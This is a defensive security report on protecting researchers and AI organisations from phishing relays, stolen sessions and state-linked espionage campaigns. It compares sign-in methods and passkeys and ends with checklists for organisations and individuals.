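NIST accepted the first two steps years ago. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare a trusted network to an airport's boarding area, where everyone is considered safe because they have passed the same checkpoint. They say perimeter firewalls block attackers from the internet but cannot protect remote workers or cloud services. An attacker who opens a think tank's mailbox on Microsoft's servers does not pass through the think tank's firewall.

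How easily a defender can tell an intruder from a permitted user depends on which records the defender can see. In September, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions in which the attacker used one session to reach the victim's list of applications, document store and mail service within 15 minutes. Microsoft notes that each request looks ordinary alone, and that only the sequence reveals the intruder. That sequence appears in the provider's logs, which a firewall does not have.

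ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that nearly 80% of its detections involved no malware. This only partly supports the fifth step, because the figure covers every kind of attacker and because CrowdStrike did detect these intrusions, which shows that attacks without malware can sometimes be detected.

### One relay attack and seven controls

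Suppose an attacker leads an analyst to a relay page while she is at her desk with a work laptop. She signs in to Microsoft 365 with a password and a one-time code. In the table, "endpoint software" means the security software on her laptop.

| Control | Messages and link | Fake page and sign-in | Use of the stolen session | What could still stop it or raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | A harmless email from a free account, then a link in an existing conversation | Nothing | Nothing while the thief only reads | A sender who imitates an organisation, or a link that someone has already reported |
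| Link scanner | Often just a human-verification check or a decoy page | The destination again, if the scanner rechecks links at each click | Nothing | A recheck after investigators have identified the site |
| Firewall | Ordinary mail traffic | An encrypted connection to a well-known hosting network | Nothing, because the thief connects directly to Microsoft | A site name that is very new or already on a blocklist |
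| VPN | Ordinary traffic, if she uses it | The same encrypted connection | Nothing | Nothing alone, but Microsoft can refuse sign-ins that do not come through it |
| Endpoint software | A mail program and a browser | A web page, with no new file or program | Nothing | A browser warning about a known phishing site |
| MFA | Nothing | A correct password and a correct code | No new request, since the session already counts as verified | A passkey, which does not work on the fake site |
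| Conditional access | Nothing | A sign-in from the relay's address that satisfies the MFA rule | Later requests, if the rules cover them | A rule that requires a managed device or a known network |

The firewall row explains most of the problem. The analyst's browser connects to the relay, the relay connects to Microsoft, and the thief later connects to Microsoft too. Only the first connection crosses her employer's network, and even that one doesn't if she opens the link on her phone over mobile data.

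The controls in the last two rows have the best chance of stopping the sign-in, and they belong to the identity provider. Microsoft advises organisations to add conditional access policies to MFA for this reason. How well those policies work depends on the rules an organisation chooses, since a relay like TA419's satisfies a rule that requires only MFA.

### Why filters and scanners find so little

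A mail filter checks for known bad senders, dangerous attachments and suspicious links. TA419's first emails had no attachment or link, so a filter could check little except the sender and the wording. A free mail account is hardly suspicious, since many real academics use one. The usual sender checks confirm that a message came from the mail service named in the address, so a message sent from a free account passes.

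The link arrives later, and human-verification checks and decoy pages can keep a scanner from reaching the fake sign-in page. In its March analysis of Tycoon 2FA, Microsoft (2026) reports that the kit's checks changed often and drew randomised images to defeat automated tools, and that the kit also screened visitors by browser and location. Elastic found that it showed a blank page to people using Linux desktops, probably because its makers assumed these users were likely to be security researchers.

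A security team member who opens a reported link from an analysis machine and finds a harmless page therefore learns very little. The team should still ask whether the recipient opened the link and what appeared on the screen.

Blocking the site's address is also difficult. Most of the kit's addresses were on Cloudflare's network, which an organisation could not block without losing access to many ordinary websites. Individual host names often lasted only 24 to 72 hours, so a blocklist could be out of date by the time it reached a customer. The parent domains sometimes stayed registered for weeks or months, so they are better to block than the full address in one email.

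The first link can also point to a well-known domain. Microsoft saw chains of redirects through its own Azure storage, Google's services, the website builder Wix and TikTok before the victim reached the relay. Elastic adds that a page on Google's hosting benefits from Google's reputation. A rule that trusts well-known domains will therefore let the first link through, and a cautious reader who checks where it leads might trust it too.

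Some mail systems check a link again when the user clicks it, or remove a delivered message once they have new information. Both features are useful because they give investigators time to identify the site after the email arrives. They help less when a campaign has fewer than ten targets and nobody has reported it yet.

### Conversations that leave the employer's systems

Attackers can avoid the mail filter by writing to a personal mailbox or calling a private phone. In September, Microsoft described intrusions that began in May 2026. They often started with a call or message to an employee's personal number. The attacker claimed to be from the IT helpdesk, said that a passkey or sign-in setting needed an urgent update, and sent a link, sometimes by text message. The link led to a relay page or a request to enter a device code.

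If the employee used an unmonitored personal phone, the company's security software might have no record of the visit. Microsoft found that the employee's memory of the call was sometimes the only evidence of how the attack began. Microsoft's description of the campaign mentions possible extortion and does not identify a state sponsor, so the campaign shows how the method works but is not evidence of espionage against researchers.

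People who impersonate senior US officials also use private channels. A December 2025 FBI notice describes impersonators who had been contacting people since 2023, including officials' relatives and acquaintances. They used encrypted messaging apps, and in some conversations they asked about US policy. A policy expert could easily think such a conversation was normal, and the employer's mail system would have no copy of it.

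Researchers often meet their contacts at conferences and keep talking on Signal or WhatsApp, so a ban on private messaging would be hard to enforce. It is more practical to give staff one place to report approaches on any channel, including those on their own phones, and to ask them to keep the messages.

### TA415 and the use of trusted services

An attacker who runs code on a victim's computer has to send it instructions and retrieve data from it. Connections to an unknown server can attract attention, so some groups use services that the victim's organisation already trusts. TA415's 2025 campaign against specialists on US-China relations is a well-described example. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* gives the steps:

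1. In July, targets received an invitation that appeared to come from the US-China Business Council, to a closed briefing on US relations with Taiwan and China. Later emails used the name of John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, and asked for comments on draft sanctions legislation.
2. The emails typically linked to a password-protected archive on Dropbox, Zoho WorkDrive or OpenDrive.
3. The archive contained a shortcut file and a hidden folder. Opening the shortcut displayed a damaged PDF and started a script that Proofpoint calls WhirlCoil.
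4. WhirlCoil downloaded a genuine component of Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft programming tool. It also scheduled itself to run every two hours, under a name that resembled routine Google or Microsoft maintenance.
5. The script used that component to open a remote tunnel, a feature that lets programmers work on one computer from another. It sent the operators the code they needed to connect, with details of the computer and the contents of several of the user's folders.
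6. The operators could then browse the computer's files and run commands on it.

Nearly every connection in this sequence went to a company the target's organisation probably used already. The operators also sent their emails through Cloudflare's VPN service, which hid their location. The archive's password would normally have prevented a scanner from reading its contents. The damaged PDF gave the victim an innocent explanation for why nothing useful had opened. A researcher who receives a broken file from an unconfirmed sender should report it rather than ask for another copy.

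TA415 had used Google's services in the same way in 2024. That August, Proofpoint found malware called Voldemort that received its instructions through Google Sheets. The campaign impersonated tax authorities and reached dozens of organisations, and Proofpoint later attributed it to TA415 with high confidence. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google discovered another piece of the group's malware, aimed at government bodies, in late October 2024.

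That program communicated through Google Calendar. According to The Record's *China-linked hackers exploit Google Calendar in cyberattacks on governments*, the program created an event dated 30 May 2023 and put encrypted stolen data in the description. The attackers put encrypted commands in other events. The program regularly checked for these commands, carried them out and reported the results in new events. A firewall would have recorded a computer connecting to Google Calendar, as most office computers do all day.

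SecurityWeek's *Details Emerge on Chinese Hacking Operation Impersonating US Lawmaker* describes the 2025 campaign as using a remote tunnel instead of conventional malware. That is accurate for the remote-control part, which relied on Microsoft's own software. But WhirlCoil was a malicious script, and the attack failed unless the victim ran it. This makes the campaign quite different from the theft of a session through a relay:

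| | Relay attack | TA415 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim does | Signs in on a fake page | Opens a file |
| Traces on the laptop | Little beyond browser history | A script, a scheduled task and a running tunnel |
| Whether a passkey helps | Yes, at the fake page | No, because the file does not ask for a sign-in |
| Whether a managed-device rule helps | Usually | Not much, since the operators work from the managed device |
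| What removes the attacker | Ending the sessions | Cleaning or replacing the computer, then ending the sessions |

Endpoint software had several chances to stop TA415's method. A shortcut that starts a hidden script is unusual on a policy analyst's laptop, and so is a new task that runs every two hours. Network monitoring could also help, because Proofpoint published detection rules for connections to the site that distributes Visual Studio Code. A think tank whose staff don't write software could block remote tunnels outright. This would be harder for an AI company, whose engineers may use tunnels every day. It would have to look for tunnels on computers whose users don't need them.

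The evidence for a state connection is better for TA415 than for most groups in this field. Proofpoint cites 2020 US indictments that describe TA415 as a private contractor in Chengdu, operating as Chengdu 404 Network Technology. Members reportedly claimed links to China's Ministry of State Security. Indictments are accusations, but these name a company and individuals, and nobody has published anything comparable about TA419.

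### Where network restrictions still help

Network location can still help if the identity provider checks it. Suppose a think tank's mailboxes accept sign-ins only from the office's internet address. A relay sends the stolen password and code from the attacker's server, so Microsoft refuses the sign-in even though both are correct. Staff who travel can connect through the VPN, which then becomes an obstacle for the attacker.

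This reply is right about rules that name specific networks, but rules that allow a whole country are much weaker. UNC6508 signed in from US addresses, and the group that Volexity tracks as UTA0355 downloaded a victim's mail through a connection that appeared to come from the victim's area.

A rule that accepts sign-ins only from managed devices, meaning computers the organisation has registered and controls, suits researchers better because it works wherever they take their laptops. One of the intrusions in Microsoft's September account began with a sign-in from an unmanaged device. A managed-device rule would probably have blocked that sign-in, even though the attacker completed MFA.

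These rules don't cover personal accounts, and administrators tend to make exceptions for phones, guests and old mail programs. A rule applied at sign-in may also fail to cover a session stolen afterwards, unless session binding ties the session to one device. Microsoft saw a group called Storm-2755 use stolen tokens to keep sessions alive, with new sign-ins about every 30 minutes, and nobody detected it until defenders revoked the sessions.

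A think tank that gives everyone a laptop could introduce a managed-device rule without much trouble. A university would find this harder because it has visiting scholars, students and professors who work on their own computers, so it might start with administrators and the people most likely to be targets.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of large files such as model weights. They do little to protect a mailbox, because it is small and the thief downloads it directly from Microsoft, not through the employer's network.

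Perimeter controls do stop other attacks on the same people. OpenAI concluded that its existing controls had kept the 2024 malware emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. A firewall that hid outdated research servers from the internet might have kept UNC6508 out of the institutions it entered. Organisations should keep these defences, but should not rely on them to protect Microsoft or Google accounts.

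The reply therefore qualifies the argument but does not refute it. An office network address or a registered laptop helps because the identity provider uses it when deciding whether to allow a sign-in, so the decision still happens at the identity check.

### Zero trust and the deceived user

Security specialists had criticised reliance on the network perimeter long before these campaigns. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the idea of removing trust based on network location, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of principles for deciding who gets access as though an attacker were already on the network. An organisation following these principles does not trust a user or computer just because of where they are or who owns the computer.

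When the analyst asks to open a folder, a component that NIST calls the policy decision point checks her identity, the state of her laptop and the organisation's rules. It may also check the time, her location and how she normally works. A second component, the policy enforcement point, then allows or blocks the connection. Permission to open the folder does not let her open other systems, and the organisation can check her again during the session if something changes.

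This improves on a firewall in two ways. A stolen account gives an attacker access only to what its owner could open, so an analyst's session should not reach the payroll system or a training cluster. The decision point can also detect unusual behaviour, such as a person suddenly reading hundreds of files from an unfamiliar computer, and refuse further access.

Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that, even under zero trust, an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. They expected attackers to concentrate on the accounts with the most useful permissions, and suggested that attackers might respond to zero trust by phishing for the second proof as well as the password. Recent relay attacks and approval requests fit that prediction.

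Their survey of products in 2020 found the market too immature for widespread adoption. That judgement is now dated, because NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* has since described example systems built with 24 collaborators, and ITPro reports that the US National Security Agency has published two phases of implementation guidelines. A small institute doesn't need to buy a complete system. It could put two of the main principles into practice by requiring managed devices and removing access that people no longer need.

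A well-built system can check whether a particular person on a particular device is allowed to do something, but it cannot reliably detect whether someone has lied to that person about why they should do it. UTA0355's victim approved a real prompt because the operators said it would open a conference site. A developer who runs a container from a fake client is likewise using an authorised account and computer.

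Sometimes an attack succeeds without the user giving up any access. Suppose someone impersonating a former White House official asks a policy expert for her views, and she emails them an unpublished draft on export controls. She is authorised to open and send the draft, so an access rule wouldn't stop her. Some organisations restrict which documents staff can send outside, but an expert whose job is to consult outsiders would need constant exceptions. Only checking the correspondent's identity would have protected the draft.

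## Choosing sign-in methods that a fake page cannot relay

A fake page can relay a password or one-time code to the real site because neither is tied to the website where the user enters it. The remedy is a sign-in method whose response depends on which website requested it.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the standard SP 800-63B-4, calls this property phishing resistance. It defines this as a sign-in protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). A method that is safe only when the user reads the address bar therefore does not qualify, however well trained the user is. NIST also excludes every method in which the user types in a code, because a typed code is not tied to the session it was meant for.

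### Six methods compared

All six methods below help against a thief who has only the password. They differ in what else they stop.

| Method | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost | If the device is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Use of a stolen password alone | A relay, or takeover of the phone number | No new hardware, but needs phone coverage | The phone company moves the number to a new SIM card |
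| Authenticator code | The same, and takeover of the phone number | A relay | A free app | The codes are gone unless the owner has a backup |
| Push approval | Use of a stolen password, if the owner refuses the prompt | A relay, or repeated prompts until the owner gives in | A free app and a smartphone | The owner enrols a new phone |
| Push with number matching | The same, and most repeated-prompt attacks | A relay that displays the number | A free app and a smartphone | The owner enrols a new phone |
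| Synchronised passkey | A relay | Takeover of the account that stores the passkey | Free on recent phones and laptops | The passkey returns when the owner restores that account |
| Hardware security key | A relay, and copying of the key from a cloud account | Attacks that avoid or follow the sign-in | About $55 a key, and each person needs two | The owner uses the second key and removes the lost one |

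Text messages are the weakest choice because an attacker may persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, which then receives the codes. Codes sent over the telephone network are the only method that NIST currently classes as "restricted". An organisation that still uses them must offer an alternative and plan for when they become unacceptable.

With push approval, the owner taps yes or no on a phone. An attacker who has the password can send prompt after prompt until the owner taps yes to make them stop. Number matching makes this much harder, because the owner has to type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone. But it doesn't stop a relay, which copies the number from Microsoft's page to the fake one, where the owner sees it and types it into the phone.

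A synchronised passkey moves between a person's devices through a password manager or a cloud account. A hardware security key is a device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, and it never releases the secret stored on it. Both resist phishing. NIST does not allow synchronised passkeys at the highest of its three assurance levels because software can copy them, but they are still a large improvement for most policy experts and academics. Hardware keys make more sense for administrators, and for engineers whose accounts can access training data or model weights.

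A common hardware key costs about $55, according to The Next Web, so two for each person at a 40-person institute would cost about $4,400. Inconvenience may be a bigger drawback than the price, since people have to carry the key when they sign in on a new device.

### How a passkey signs in

When an analyst creates a passkey, her device generates two linked keys. The private key stays on the device or in her password manager, and the service stores the public key. The service can use the public key to check a signature but cannot use it to make one. Each later sign-in works as follows:

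1. The service sends a challenge, a long random value that it will accept only once.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that made the request. It takes this address from its own connection, so the page cannot choose it.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that site. If it finds one, it asks the analyst to unlock it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge together with the site's identity.
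5. The service checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the signed identity is its own. If everything matches, it opens a session.

Leaving out some minor fields, the calculation in step 4 is:

*signature = Sign(private key, hash(site's domain) + flags + hash(challenge + page address))*

A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The flags record whether the owner was present and whether she unlocked the passkey. Any fingerprint she uses to unlock it stays on the device.

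Now suppose her institute's sign-in page is at login.institute.example, and her passkey belongs to institute.example. An attacker's relay runs at login.institute-files.example and has just fetched a fresh challenge from the real service. The attacker has three ways to ask for a signature:

| What the fake page requests | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| A signature for institute-files.example, its own domain | On the device, which has no passkey for that domain |
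| A signature for institute.example | In the browser, which refuses because the page is on a different domain |
| A new passkey for the lookalike site, whose signature the relay then forwards | At the real service, which has no matching public key and finds the wrong site in the signed data |

The analyst may never realize the page is fake. A fake browser window drawn on the page, like TA419's, can show her the correct Microsoft address, but the browser uses the address it actually connected to.

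Signing in on a laptop with a passkey stored on a phone is also safe against a distant attacker. The laptop shows a QR code for the phone to scan, and the two devices must be close enough to exchange a short-range radio signal. If a fake page shows the victim a QR code copied from the attacker's computer, the victim's phone is too far from that computer to complete the connection.

NIST calls the passkey method verifier name binding. It considers channel binding, a rarer method used by US government smart cards, more secure because it prevents relaying even if an attacker obtains a fraudulent certificate for the real domain.

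Universities should also watch for abandoned project sites. A browser lets a page on any subdomain request a passkey that belongs to the parent domain, so an attacker who took over an old site at lab.university.example could obtain a signature. The signed page address would still be wrong, so the service must check it strictly in step 5.

Passkeys alone do not stop device code and OAuth attacks, which use the provider's real site, or the theft of a session cookie after sign-in.

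### What Google measured

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues studied real attacks on Google accounts. A login challenge is the extra proof that Google requests when a sign-in looks suspicious. The researchers reviewed sign-in records from February to May 2018 for accounts that investigators already knew attackers had targeted. For each type of challenge, they calculated the share that attackers failed. The targeted attacks produced 453 challenges on 214 accounts.

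| Challenge | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Authenticator code | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Yes-or-no prompt on a phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 28 | Two attacks, both stopped |

Prompts probably did better than text messages because they showed the location and type of the device signing in, so some victims noticed that it was not theirs. An attacker who connects from the victim's area removes part of that warning.

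The percentages are per challenge, not per person, and a persistent attacker can trigger several challenges. If each text-message challenge independently stopped 76% of attempts, an account would survive three attempts only 44% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). Attempts on one person are not independent, so the 44% is rough, but 76% clearly overstates the safety of someone who is targeted repeatedly.

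The attackers also skipped 43% of the phone prompts in the targeted attacks to look for an easier kind of challenge, compared with 12% of the text-message codes. The researchers counted a skipped challenge as blocked.

Thomas and Moscicki (2019) also report in *New research* that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during Google's investigation. But the published sample contains only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys, so the case for passkeys and security keys rests mainly on how they work.

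These attackers also differed from TA419. Thomas and Moscicki describe hack-for-hire groups that charged about $750 per account and kept trying for a month or more. A state-linked group may be more patient and know more about its target. The data also predate ready-made relays such as Tycoon 2FA, so text messages and prompts would probably stop fewer attacks today.

The study also measured inconvenience. In an experiment on ordinary users, 38% did not have their phone with them when Google issued a challenge. People who had already turned on two-step sign-in passed 67% of security-key challenges, compared with 82% of text-message code challenges. Nearly everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so the difficulty was probably not having the key at hand. A second key kept where the person works would help.

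### When a weaker method remains available

A passkey protects an account only if the attacker cannot get the victim to sign in another way. Proofpoint's *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* demonstrated this against Microsoft Entra ID in August 2025. Some combinations of browser and operating system, such as Safari on Windows, cannot use passkeys with Entra. Proofpoint's researchers built a relay that identified itself to Microsoft as one of these combinations, so the victim saw an error message and a list of other sign-in methods. If the victim chose an authenticator code, the relay captured the password and the session.

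The attack only works if the account has an alternative sign-in method, which administrators usually leave so that people can get back in after losing a passkey. When Proofpoint published, it had not seen the technique in real attacks and thought most attackers still had easier targets, but it expected that state-sponsored groups could use it.

Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues had already described the underlying problem in *Social Engineering Downgrade Attacks against FIDO Protocols* (2020). FIDO is the family of standards behind passkeys and security keys. They found that every site supporting FIDO among the 100 most visited let users choose a weaker sign-in method. They also built an imitation Google sign-in page that steered users away from their keys.

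Anyone who normally signs in with a passkey should treat a sudden request for a code as a warning and start again from a bookmarked sign-in page. Removing the weaker code-based method avoids relying on the user's vigilance.

Suppose an institute with 100 staff tells its board that 80 of them have passkeys. Its accounts look like this:

| What the account accepts | People | Can a relay still work? |
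|---|---|---|
| Passkey only | 30 | No |
| Passkey or authenticator code | 50 | Yes |
| Authenticator code only | 20 | Yes |

At the institute, 80% of accounts have a passkey, but only 30% accept no sign-in method that a fake page can relay. Suppose attackers write to ten staff members chosen at random, and one in ten people with a relayable method is deceived. The chance of losing at least one account is then about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Calculated from the board's 80% figure, it would be only 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

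The one-in-ten rate is invented. People who normally use a passkey might be harder to deceive because a request for a code would look odd, so the 52% is closer to an upper limit under these assumptions. The board's figure is still misleading because it includes 50 exposed people among the fully protected.

The count should include only the methods the account will accept, which may be fewer than the user has registered. A conditional access rule can require a phishing-resistant method for mail and documents even if an authenticator app is still registered. Microsoft would then refuse access even after the victim of a downgrade entered the code.

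### Account recovery and help-desk resets

People lose keys and phones, so every service needs another way in, which an attacker can try to use. In Google's data, phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address. Doerfler and colleagues think some of them already controlled the backup mailbox. An attacker who controls an old, rarely opened backup mailbox may therefore be able to get into an account that has two hardware keys.

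A synchronised passkey similarly depends on the security of the account that syncs it. Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* warns that an iCloud backup includes passkeys, passwords and browser cookies. Someone who takes over the Apple account may be able to restore the backup to another device and get into the Google account from there. Google advises adding security keys to the Apple account as well.

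OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting, introduced in April for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, that requires passkeys or security keys and turns off passwords. It also disables recovery by email and text message, so users can recover an account only with a backup passkey, a security key or a recovery key. Because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access, an impostor gains nothing by calling them, but an owner who loses these keys can lose the account permanently.

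An employer's help desk can usually reset an employee's sign-in, a power that OpenAI removed from its own support staff. An attacker can call, claim to be a researcher who lost a phone at a conference, and ask for a reset. Questions about the caller's background offer little protection. In the Google study, asking for a known phone number stopped only 26% of bulk phishing attempts, and asking for the last sign-in location stopped 10%, because phishers had collected the answers from their victims. NIST also forbids voice comparison as a biometric check.

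When someone phones to ask for a sign-in reset, it is safer for the help desk to hang up and call the employee on the number in the personnel file. A manager who knows the employee should also confirm the request in person or on video. With these checks, the reset may take a few hours, which is a burden for someone about to give a talk. A second security key in the employee's luggage would avoid the wait.

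### The fake passkey calls of 2026

Enrolment can fail too, because an intruder already in an account may be able to add their own sign-in method. In September 2026, Microsoft described intrusions that began with fake help-desk calls about urgent passkey updates and exploited this weakness.

The attackers first researched employees and the organisation's structure, probably on professional networking sites. They registered generic domains that mentioned passkeys or single sign-on, put the target organisation's name in front, and often had a site working within hours. In a few cases they made the request over Teams instead of by phone, using a colleague's account they had already taken over.

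The passkey was often only a pretext for the relay page or device code. Microsoft reconstructed one intrusion from the sign-in records:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | Someone signed in from an unmanaged device, and Microsoft asked for a second proof |
| 1 minute | The sign-in passed MFA with a method that was not phishing-resistant |
| 2 to 4 minutes | The session opened the user's list of applications, the profile and the security settings |
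| 11 to 50 minutes | The session requested document sites and mailbox services |
| 15 minutes | The session requested the service for downloading email attachments |

The records show access to these services but do not prove that the attacker opened a particular document.

After getting in, the attackers typically added their own phone number, authenticator app or code generator to the victim's account, so they could answer later MFA requests themselves. In one record Microsoft published, a new code generator appeared less than three minutes after the user's existing authenticator app last confirmed a sign-in. In another intrusion, the attacker signed in with a stolen password and a code from an authenticator app that had probably been on the account for days.

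The attackers then used automated tools to map the organisation's users, permissions and files, and collected documents and email over several hours or days. They generally took fewer than 1,000 files or messages an hour, probably to blend in with normal work.

Microsoft linked the methods to several criminal groups and did not blame any state. The groups include Storm-3121, whose access leads to extortion under the names ShinyHunters and Falcon, and Storm-3032, which extorts victims under the name Helix. Microsoft does not mention AI researchers among the targets.

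An espionage group could use the same method. The timing also helps an impostor, because many organisations are asking staff to create passkeys this autumn. Microsoft Learn's *Passkeys by default and retirement of Microsoft-provided SMS and voice authentication* (2026) describes changes between 1 September 2026 and 1 February 2027 that include a campaign prompting users to register. An employee who has just received a genuine prompt may find a call about passkeys natural.

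A passkey already set up on the account would have defeated the relay version if the account refused weaker methods, but it would not have stopped the device code version. Staff also need to know that the help desk will never send a link for enrolling a sign-in method. To enrol one, they should start from the organisation's own portal or go to the help desk in person.

### A procedure for an organisation

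1. **Count accounts by the weakest accepted method.** Include administrators, guests, shared mailboxes and recovery options. Use the identity provider's settings for this, since staff may not remember a phone number they added years ago.

2. **Give each person two phishing-resistant methods.** Start with administrators, then the people whose work makes them likely targets. A first passkey needs some other proof of identity, so enrol people face to face where possible. For remote staff, a manager can confirm the person on video before the help desk issues a short-lived code for enrolment.

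3. **Require those methods in conditional access.** Try the rule on a small group for a week or two, because old mail programs and meeting-room equipment may stop working. Keep two emergency administrator accounts with hardware keys in a safe, so that a mistake in the rule does not lock everyone out.

4. **Remove text, voice and app codes.** Do not assume that Microsoft's changes have done this. Microsoft Learn describes a temporary opt-out, and an organisation can also keep text messages by arranging its own telephone provider.

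5. **Protect enrolment separately.** Microsoft recommends requiring a fresh sign-in every time someone changes their security details, with phishing-resistant MFA and a managed device or known network. It also recommends blocking the change when the sign-in looks risky.

6. **Write down how the help desk handles a lost device.** Specify who confirms the request and which number to call. Every reset should alert both the security team and the account's owner, through a channel other than the mailbox concerned.

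7. **Test the result.** Try to sign in with each removed method, including from a browser that cannot use passkeys. Repeat the count every few months, because exceptions tend to accumulate.

Organisations that use Google Workspace can also offer staff the Advanced Protection Program. Google's *Enable user enrollment in the Advanced Protection Program* tells administrators to supply security keys or passkeys, arrange a backup for each user and list the outside applications they trust. Google says administrators cannot make enrolment mandatory, so they need to check who has joined.

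Think tanks and nonprofits that use Microsoft 365 may qualify for Microsoft's free AccountGuard service (*What is AccountGuard?*). It notifies members when Microsoft verifies that a known state-linked group has threatened or compromised them, and offers discounted security keys. It can also cover staff members' personal Outlook or Hotmail accounts. AccountGuard does not enforce any sign-in method, so members still have to carry out the steps above.

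### A procedure for one person with personal accounts

An independent analyst, or an academic who works from a private mailbox, can do most of this in an afternoon.

1. **Get two security keys, or one key and one passkey.** Keep the spare somewhere other than the bag that holds the laptop. Two hardware keys cost roughly $70 to $110 and are the better choice for someone who expects to be a target.

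2. **Begin with the mailbox that resets other accounts.** Add both keys, then sign out and sign in once with each. Do this before removing anything, because an untested spare may turn out not to work.

3. **Enrol a Google account in Advanced Protection.** The program has accepted passkeys in place of hardware keys since July 2024, as Chatterjee and Hoyt (2024), in *Passkeys are now available for high risk users*, announced. According to 9to5Google's *Google now lets you enroll in the Advanced Protection Program with passkeys*, two passkeys or keys are enough, or one together with a recovery phone number and email address. Enrolment cancels existing app-specific passwords and blocks some outside applications from reading mail and files. An owner who loses access may wait a few days while Google checks the recovery request.

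4. **Strengthen a personal Microsoft account by hand.** AccountGuard accepts organisations, so it is no substitute for Advanced Protection for somebody working alone. Add a passkey and remove the phone number as a sign-in and recovery method. Microsoft is phasing out text messages for personal accounts and offers passkeys and verified email instead, but TechRadar's *Microsoft finally ends using SMS codes for account sign-in* reports no completion date. An emailed code can also pass through a relay, so a passkey is the better replacement.

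5. **Secure whatever stores the passkeys and backups.** This may be an Apple account, a Google account or a password manager. Put the two keys on it too, and on the recovery mailbox.

6. **Remove weaker methods from the remaining accounts.** Code-hosting sites, file stores and AI services matter most. ChatGPT users can turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security if they are sure they can look after the recovery key. Where a service insists on keeping a code as an alternative, an authenticator app is better than text messages, though a relay can still defeat it.

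## Limiting what a stolen session can do

Even an organisation that requires a passkey for every account should expect to have a session stolen at some point. Malware can copy a session cookie after a secure sign-in, and an attacker can persuade someone to approve a device. The harm depends on how long the stolen session works and what it can access, and the organisation can limit both before it detects a theft.

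### Session binding

Session binding ties a session to a key that stays on one device, so a copied cookie soon becomes useless elsewhere. Google's version for the Chrome browser, called Device Bound Session Credentials, works like this:

1. The analyst signs in, and the website asks her browser to start a bound session.
2. The computer's security chip generates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays in the chip, and the browser sends the public key to the website.
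3. The website stores the public key and gives the browser a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, the website sends a random challenge. The chip signs it, and the website checks the signature with the public key.
5. If the signature is correct, the website issues another short-lived cookie. The analyst notices nothing.

A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires, so a ten-minute cookie gives the thief at most ten minutes of access. After that, the website requires a signature that only the chip in the analyst's computer can produce, and the thief's session ends.

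Binding takes effect too late to stop a relay like TA419's, because the relay's own server completes the sign-in. That server can offer the website its own key or behave like an older browser that has no key. A passkey defeats the fake page, and binding then protects the genuine session that follows. Neither helps much if malware stays on the analyst's laptop, because the attacker can work through her browser while the chip keeps signing.

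Google began testing the feature with Workspace accounts in Chrome on Windows in July 2025 and made it generally available to Windows users in April 2026, with Macs to follow. The feature works only on websites that have added support for it. On a computer without a suitable chip, Chrome falls back to an ordinary session.

Microsoft's equivalent, token protection, is a conditional access rule that accepts a sign-in token only from the device that received it. In 2025 it covered connections to Microsoft's mail, document and meeting services from desktop programs such as Outlook and Teams on Windows computers registered with the organisation. It did not cover Microsoft 365 in a browser, where TA419's relay operated. Both companies have been adding support for more platforms and applications, so an administrator should check the current lists before relying on either feature.

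| How the attacker gets in | Chrome's session binding | Microsoft's token protection, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware copies a browser cookie | The copy fails within minutes, on websites that support binding | No help |
| Malware copies a token from a desktop program | No help | The copy fails on another computer |
| A relay completes the sign-in | No help | No help for browser sessions |
| The victim enters a device code | No help | Blocks the covered services, unless the attacker has registered a computer |
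| Malware stays on the victim's laptop | No help | No help |

Storm-2372's habit of registering its own computers matters for the device code row because a token bound to one of those computers passes the check. An organisation that turns on token protection therefore also needs to control who can register a device.

### Session lifetimes

Where binding is unavailable, an organisation can make people sign in more often. For accounts at the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST recommends ending sessions after 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. At the highest level, it requires a new sign-in at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes without activity. Microsoft's refresh tokens can last indefinitely if somebody keeps using them.

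With a fixed 24-hour limit, a thief who steals a session at a random moment has 12 hours left on average, which is plenty of time to copy a mailbox. The limit helps more against a spy who wants to read new mail for months, because the spy has to steal a new session every day and could make a mistake each time.

Frequent sign-in prompts also create a security risk. Someone who signs in eight times a day is unlikely to question a ninth request, even if it comes from a fake page. A passkey removes most of that danger and reduces the effort to a touch or a PIN. It therefore makes sense to introduce passkeys before shortening sessions.

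The limit should also depend on the account. Anthropic requires hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities (accounts with unusual powers over its cloud systems), according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report. An administrator who changes sign-in rules twice a week would barely notice an hourly prompt, but it would be hard to justify for a policy analyst who reads mail on a registered laptop.

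### Replacing long-lived keys

Programs, like people, need credentials. If malware copies a permanent access key from a developer's computer, the attacker can use that key from anywhere until someone replaces it.

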